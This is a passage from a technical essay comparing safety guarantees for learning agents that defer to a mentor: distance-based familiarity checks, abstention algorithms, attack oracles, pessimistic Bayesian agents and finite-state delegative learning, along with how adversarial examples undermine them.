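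Conversely, anyone who already has a perfect classifier can build an aligned distance by setting it to 0 when the classifier gives two inputs the same label and to 1 otherwise. This distance has the same form as the trivial distance based on the mentor's actions.

An agent that can ask the mentor needs much less than alignment, so the lemma does not imply that every *safe* distance is this hard to build. For example, a distance could put 7s written with a bar and 7s written without one in separate clusters, further from each other than a plain 7 is from a 1. This violates alignment, but the agent only has to ask one extra question, provided that ε is small enough to separate the 7s from the 1s. Even the trivial distance, which is 1 between any two distinct inputs, is safe, and it requires no knowledge of digits.

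The difficulty returns once the agent also has to stop asking. Suppose local generalization holds with constant L, and N balls of radius ε cover all possible states. Someone could ask the mentor about the centre of each ball and from then on use the answer for the nearest centre. This policy never loses more than L · ε in payoff at any step, so if N and L · ε are both small, it nearly matches the mentor after only N answers. Building such a distance is about as hard as in Lemma 4 when N equals the number of classes, and the result is trivial when N equals the number of states, because the mentor must then answer for every state. A useful distance lies somewhere between, and permission to ask makes it easier to build only to the extent that the mentor can answer more questions.

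Tolerating a loss of L · ε helps only if harm comes in degrees. If a wrong action is certain to cause a catastrophe and the right one carries no risk, the loss from reusing advice is either 0 or 1. Any bound below 1 then means that the advice is right everywhere within the ball.

Satisfying local generalization can be harder than finding a safe policy. Suppose a policy always stays safe by braking whenever an obstacle appears, and a designer treats all the states where it brakes as similar. In one of those states the mentor steers left around the obstacle, but copying that action in another would take the car off a cliff. Grouping states by a safe network's actions is therefore not enough, because the distance has to reflect what the mentor does.

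### Matching the network and the mentor at once

Let s' be a state that the agent has asked about, and consider all states within ε of it. Suppose that

- the network proposes the same action throughout this ball,
- the mentor would choose the same action throughout this ball, and
- the two actions agree at s'.

Then the network is right throughout the ball, because for any state s in it, the network's proposal in s equals its proposal in s', which equals the mentor's action in s', which equals the mentor's action in s.

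So if the network is right at s' and wrong at some s within ε, at least one of the first two conditions is false. Either the network's answer changed inside the ball, and the distance misdescribes the network, or the mentor's answer changed, and the distance misdescribes the world. A sensitivity example is an error of the first type and an invariance example an error of the second. (Both answers can also change to the same new action, in which case there is no error.)

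Safety depends on whether the distance matches the mentor's behavior, not on whether it matches what the network treats as similar. The familiarity check accepts a proposed action in state s only if the mentor chose it at some stored state within ε of s. If the mentor's action is constant within ε of every stored state, any accepted proposal is correct, however erratic the network is. This is why pixel distance protected the agent from the altered stop sign.

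A distance that also matches the network lets the agent ask fewer questions. If all three conditions hold, every proposal in the ball passes the check, and unfamiliarity never makes the agent ask there. If the network is constant across the ball but wrong at s', it is wrong throughout the ball, and the agent asks on every visit until further training corrects the network. In a locally elastic network, one training query might correct the network throughout the ball.

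The MNIST experiments isolate the more dangerous failure. The provably robust network of Zhang and colleagues (2019) meets the first and third conditions around most test digits, for L_∞ changes of up to 0.4. Any error it makes there must therefore come from a change in the human label.

A designer can check the condition on the network by calculation. If the network scores its preferred action at least 0.6 higher than any other, and the difference between two scores changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, its answer is constant within a distance of 0.3. Checking the condition on the mentor instead requires asking people about inputs throughout the ball, or knowing enough about the task to be sure that their answer would not change.

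### Identical training, different answers

Without further assumptions, the designer cannot infer the network's behaviour in the ball from its training record alone. Litman and Guo's Theorem E.7 shows that for any input z not in the training data, there are two smooth networks whose outputs and gradients agree on every training input at every moment of training, but whose outputs at z change by different amounts.

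The proof constructs the second network from the first. Let F(w, x) be the output of the first network with weights w on input x, and define

F̃(w, x) = F(w, x) + ψ(x) · φ(w).

The function ψ is a smooth bump that is zero at all training inputs and nonzero at z, and φ is a smooth function of the weights that has different values at the start and end of training. The extra term and its gradient with respect to the weights are zero on the training inputs, so both networks have the same losses and follow the same path through weight space. At z, the extra term changes by ψ(z) times the change in φ.

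If φ is zero at the initial weights, the two networks initially give the same output for every input. If z is a slightly altered stop sign, then after the same training, with the same losses and gradients throughout, one network can output "stop" for z and the other "continue". All gradient similarities between training inputs are also the same in both networks, so measuring them more carefully would not show which network the designer has.

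The theorem is limited because its "networks" are arbitrary smooth functions of weights and inputs, and no standard architecture contains a bump placed around one particular picture. It also rules out only certificates based on the training inputs alone. Running the two networks on z reveals the difference, and a proof like the one for Zhang and colleagues' network uses the actual weights to cover a whole ball.

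The main theorem of the same paper shows that when training minimizes squared error, the changes in the outputs on the training data determine the changes on new inputs exactly, through a linear formula. In an experiment, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with the true changes, even though the gradients had shifted so much. This is compatible with the point above, because the formula uses the network's gradients at the new inputs throughout training, and those gradients are what differs between F and F̃.

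Litman and Guo recover a guarantee from the training inputs by assuming that the network is smooth. Their bound depends on the fill distance h, the largest distance from any possible input to its nearest training input. If the inputs vary in D dimensions and the network's output has m continuous derivatives with respect to the input, with m greater than D/2, the unpredictable part of the change at new inputs is at most proportional to h^(m − D/2). The constant of proportionality depends partly on how strongly the network's gradients vary between inputs. Networks built from ReLU units do not satisfy the smoothness condition because their outputs have kinks.

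The fill distance h is closely related to the agent's problem, since every state lies within ε of a training input exactly when h is at most ε. With n well-spread training inputs, h shrinks only like n^(−1/D), and the bound shrinks like n^(−(m/D − 1/2)). Litman and Guo describe the bound as useful only when m is much larger than D. For D = 20, roughly the dimension that Salvatore and colleagues estimate for one category of natural images, a network with m = 11 derivatives would need about a million times as much data to halve the bound. A network with 40 derivatives would need only 1.6 times as much, but the designer would have to know that the network is that smooth between the training inputs, where the training record contains no evidence of its smoothness.

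## Guarantees with an imperfect distance or with none

Any computed distance will sometimes be wrong, whether it comes from a neural network or from coordinates a designer chose. The regret bound of Plaut and colleagues assumes that the agent computes every distance exactly. They compare this to perfect out-of-distribution detection, which remains a major open problem, and leave a more realistic model of detection to future work. But their proof uses the distance at only two points, so the effect of errors is easy to work out.

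### What errors in the distance cost

Suppose local generalization holds with constant L under the true distance, and the computed distance is never smaller than the true one but can be too large by up to η. If the computed distance is within ε, the true one is too, so the loss from a mistake is still at most L · ε. But the agent may ask more questions. The packing argument relied on stored states being more than ε apart, and now their true distance may be only ε − η, so the last term of the query bound becomes |A| · (diam/(ε − η))^n. If η is half of ε, this term grows by a factor of 4 in two dimensions and 1,024 in ten. If η is as large as ε, the argument gives no limit, and the agent might ask at every step.

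Now suppose the computed distance can be too small by up to η. The agent then accepts stored advice from states as far away as ε + η, and the bound on total regret becomes

additive regret ≤ L · (ε + η) · R,

where R again bounds the expected number of wrong proposals. The query bound does not change. As with a fixed yes-or-no check, the bound now grows with R as runs get longer. For the total to vanish, η has to shrink faster than 1/R.

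For example, take spots on an X-ray, with an invented L of 0.2 per millimetre and computed distances up to 0.01 mm too small. With one dimension and the settings that Plaut and colleagues recommend, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Steps T | ε (mm) | R | Regret bound, exact distances | Regret bound, η = 0.01 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 10^8 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
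| 10^12 | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.0002 | 2 |

If the mentor never errs, the additive regret is an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, so a bound of 2 guarantees nothing.

A designer who knows η can subtract it from the threshold, which restores the original safety bound as long as ε is larger than η. In the table, this stops working at 10^4 steps. The designer can also keep R from growing by having the agent ask training questions on a fixed share of steps. This works if the mentor's policy belongs to a class with a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the most mistakes the best possible learner can make on any sequence of inputs. If the dimension is 10 and the agent asks on 10% of steps, R is at most 100 however long the run. The regret bound then settles near 0.2 rather than going to zero, and the agent never becomes self-sufficient because it keeps asking questions.

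Errors proportional to the distance are much less harmful. If the true distance is at most four times the computed one, the loss from a mistake is at most 4 · L · ε, as if L were four times larger, and the total regret still goes to zero. Metamers and altered stop signs are more dangerous because their computed distance from a stored scene can be almost zero while the stored advice is fatal, and no constant factor can correct that error.

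Some checks are accurate most of the time but occasionally fail completely. Let p be the probability that the check accepts a wrong proposal which it should have rejected. The regret is then at most R · (L · ε + p). With R at 100 and p at 0.1%, these failures add 0.1 to the bound. But p applies only to steps where the proposal is wrong, and a designer who measures the check's failure rate on ordinary inputs may get a far lower figure. If one alteration fools both the proposing network and the check, p could be close to 1.

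### The largest of several distances

If no single distance is reliable, the designer can compute several candidates d₁, …, d_m and use the largest:

D(s, s') = max_i d_i(s, s').

Suppose that for every pair of states, at least one candidate satisfies the local generalization inequality with constant L. Then D satisfies it too. For any pair s and s', pick a candidate i that works for that pair:

|μ(s, π^m(s)) − μ(s, π^m(s'))| ≤ L · d_i(s, s') ≤ L · D(s, s').

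The second step holds because D is at least as large as every candidate. The candidate that works can differ from pair to pair, and the designer doesn't need to know which one it is. The condition is also necessary, because D always equals one of the candidates. Local generalization therefore fails for D only at pairs where every candidate is too small.

In the earlier driving example, asking whenever either distance exceeded the threshold caught the altered stop sign but not the cable, and D gives the same results. To catch the cable, the designer would need a third candidate distance based on another sensor that can detect it.

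Candidate distances on different scales need rescaling, for instance by dividing each one by its own threshold. The agent also has to find a *single* stored state that is close under every candidate. If it runs a separate nearest-neighbour search for each distance, the scene with the altered stop sign might be close in pixels to an old picture of the same corner without the sign, and close in the embedding to an open road somewhere else. Both searches would support "continue", although neither stored scene is close to the present one under D.

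The agent asks more under the combined distance. Every ball of radius ε under D lies inside a ball of the same radius under each candidate, so the covering number of D is at least as large as the largest covering number among the candidates. It can be as large as the product of the candidates' covering numbers at radius ε/2. So if pixel distance is one of the candidates, the agent has the same coverage problem as with pixel distance alone.

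### Networks that share errors

The designer could leave out pixel distance and combine the embeddings of several separately trained networks. This helps only to the extent that the networks make different errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two networks puts 1% of dangerous pictures too close to a stored scene. If the errors are independent, both networks fail on 0.01% of dangerous pictures. If the second network repeats 40% of the first one's errors, both fail on 0.4%.

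In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples often transfer between networks. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves, trained two networks with different architectures on one half, and trained a third network with the first one's architecture on the other half. Then they changed test digits by about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, which was just enough to fool the first network every time. These digits fooled the second network 26.2% of the time and the third 5.9% of the time. Enlarging the same changes to 0.1 raised these rates to 98% and 43%. Random noise of either size caused errors less than 3% of the time.

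These percentages come from small networks and should not be applied to present ones. They also include any wrong answer, whereas D fails only if the altered picture comes close to the same stored scene in every embedding. Sabour and colleagues found that other networks usually did not give their altered photographs the intended label. But Szegedy and colleagues made each alteration for only one network, so their figures may understate what an attacker who knows all the networks could do.

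### Abstaining on a batch of inputs

Some guarantees use no distance. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies a classifier that may abstain. It learns from n labelled examples, then receives n unlabelled test inputs all at once. An attacker who knows the classifier may have replaced any of these test inputs with anything. The paper assumes that the correct labels follow some rule in a known class with VC dimension d, a measure of the class's richness.

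Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier h. It then searches the class for another rule that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on accepted test inputs that make up more than a share ε of the test batch. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which the two disagree and searches again. Otherwise it stops. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. When the algorithm stops, the accepted inputs that h gets wrong make up at most a share ε of the batch. The correct rule also fits the training examples, so the search would have found it if it disagreed with h more often.

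Suppose the largest X-ray spot labeled "ignore" in training is 2.9 mm, the smallest labeled "biopsy" is 3.2 mm, the designer knows the correct rule is a threshold, and h places the threshold at 3.05 mm. If many spots in the batch measure between 2.9 and 3.05 mm, Rejectron rejects them, because a lower threshold can fit the training labels and disagree with h on those spots. It accepts a 0.5 mm spot even if no training example was near that size, because every threshold that fits the labels classifies it as "ignore". A distance-based check would flag that spot, but Rejectron relies on knowledge of the class of rules instead of a distance.

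With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of errors in the batch is at most

ε* = √((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ),

and the algorithm rejects at most the same share of the original, unaltered inputs. Rejections of altered inputs have no fixed limit. If an attacker replaces 30% of the batch, Rejectron may reject all of those and a share ε* on top.

For a class of VC dimension 2 and a million inputs, ε* is about 0.9%. An attacker who finds one input on which h is wrong could put 9,000 copies of it in the batch, and the classifier might answer every copy wrongly. With 100 million inputs, the share falls to 0.1%, but the number of permitted errors rises to about 105,000. When a single error can be fatal, an agent needs that number to fall. A stricter ε would not solve the problem, because allowing less than one error per batch raises the bound on rejections of ordinary inputs above 100%.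 Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes no algorithm can push errors and rejections together below a constant times √(d/n).

The guarantee also weakens quickly if no rule in the class is perfect. If the best rule is wrong on a share η of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee less than the order of √η in errors and rejections, so a 1% error rate for the best rule can mean about 10% in errors and rejections. The test inputs also have to be collected before the classifier answers. A hospital can collect a night's scans and have a doctor read the rejected ones, but a self-driving car has to act on each scene as it appears.

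### Learning from attacks

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies a learner that never abstains. Each input x has a set U(x) of possible alterations. The learner does not know this set, but it can use a perfect attack oracle. The oracle is a program that takes a classifier and a labelled input x, and either certifies that the classifier is right on every alteration in U(x) or returns one that it gets wrong.

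The simplest algorithm goes through the training examples repeatedly, learns from every alteration the oracle returns, and stops after a complete pass without an error. It needs on the order of (D + log(1/δ))/ε examples and D times as many oracle calls, where D is the Littlestone dimension and ε is the permitted share of inputs with a harmful alteration. An X-ray scale with 1,024 possible thresholds has a Littlestone dimension of 10. With ε and δ both at 1%, the algorithm needs about 1,460 examples and 14,600 calls, ignoring constants. On a continuous scale the dimension is infinite, and no algorithm can succeed with a limited number of calls.

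The oracle still depends on a definition of similarity. As Montasser and colleagues acknowledge, someone has to specify U inside it, and a perfect oracle is generally intractable even for simple sets. The method also treats the original label as correct for every alteration in U(x). If U is an L_p ball that contains invariance examples, the oracle will report correct answers as errors, and the learner will train on the wrong labels.

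A second version of the method needs no oracle. The learner faces a real attacker and sees the correct label after each attempt. At most D attacks succeed, whatever U is and however the attacker behaves. For the 1,024 thresholds, that is at most ten. Montasser and colleagues also prove a lower bound, showing that some attacker succeeds about five times against any learner.

A limit of ten successful attacks is useless if the first one is fatal. The same Littlestone bound gives R in Plaut and colleagues' regret bound when attackers can choose any state. In that setting too, the agent may make D wrong proposals, or more if it does not ask at every step, but the familiarity check limits the harm from each one.

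### Pessimistic agents

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) replaces the distance with a prior, which assigns an initial probability to each of a countable set of models of the world. The agent updates these probabilities from its observations. At every step, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, then looks for the policy whose worst expected reward among those models is highest.

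Suppose an agent driving a car must decide whether to cross an old bridge. A model with probability 0.90 predicts that the bridge holds, one with probability 0.08 predicts that it collapses, and another has the remaining 0.02. With β = 0.85, the agent considers only the first model and crosses. With β = 0.95, it considers the first two, and the worst case is a collapse, so the agent avoids the bridge.

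An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so it can defer to a mentor. At each step, it draws a world model and a mentor model at random according to its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if the worst-case value is zero. In the long run, the models that remain in the top set all make the same predictions as the true model, and the probability of deferring goes to zero.

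Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy becomes at least as good as the mentor's in the limit. This alone would be weak protection, because the two are compared from whatever situation the agent has reached, and after a catastrophe the mentor might do no better. They also prove that, for any event in a chosen complexity class that has never happened, a suitable β ensures with as high a probability as desired that the agent will never be the first to cause it. The designers do not need to be able to describe the event. The mentor may still cause it, and once it has happened, the guarantee no longer covers it.

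These results require the true world to be among the models. Cohen and Hutter can make the set of models large enough to include every computable world, but then updating the probabilities is intractable in general. The prior also determines how far experience in one situation counts in another. If it gives enough weight to worlds where the next bridge collapses for no visible reason, the agent will not cross that bridge even after thousands of safe crossings of other bridges. The results hold in the limit for one fixed world, so they do not conflict with the impossibility theorem of Plaut and colleagues, in which the problem changes and gets harder as the run gets longer.

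### Finite worlds

Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), one of the finite-state works mentioned earlier, avoids part of this difficulty by also assuming a finite number of possible environments. An agent that can delegate decisions to a mentor then has a regret bound even if some states are traps that it can never leave. In one respect this is stronger than the metric-based result. According to Plaut and colleagues, the agent can end up better than its mentor, because its long-run reward approaches the optimum as long as the mentor avoids unsafe actions and chooses the best action with some positive probability.

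But the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states. Without a distance or a prior that links the states, an answer about one patient carries no information about another, even if they differ by only 0.1 mm in one measurement.

### The guarantees compared

| Method | What the designer must supply | Guarantee | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance with local generalization | exact distances, a mentor, and a learnable class containing the mentor's policy | total regret and the share of questions both go to zero | distances too small by a fixed amount, or too many states to cover |
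| Abstention on a batch | all test inputs in advance, and a class containing the correct rule | a small share of errors, and few rejections of ordinary inputs | one error is fatal, or the agent must act at once |
| Attack oracle | a program that finds every harmful alteration | a low error rate under those alterations | alterations outside the set, or ones that change the correct answer |
| Learning from a real attacker | the correct answer after each attack | at most D successful attacks | the first success is fatal |
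| Pessimistic Bayesian agent | a prior that includes the true world, and a mentor | probably no unprecedented event of a chosen class, and the mentor's performance in the limit | the prior omits the true world, or nobody can compute the probabilities |
| Finite states and environments | a complete list of possible environments, and a safe mentor | near-optimal long-run reward despite traps | new states keep appearing |

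All the methods that protect against even one fatal error over a whole run rely on a mentor. A hospital could add a mentor to Rejectron by sending the rejected scans to a doctor, but this would not help with errors on the scans Rejectron accepts. To catch those, the hospital could also require each accepted scan to be close to one the doctor had already read, but it would then need a distance again.
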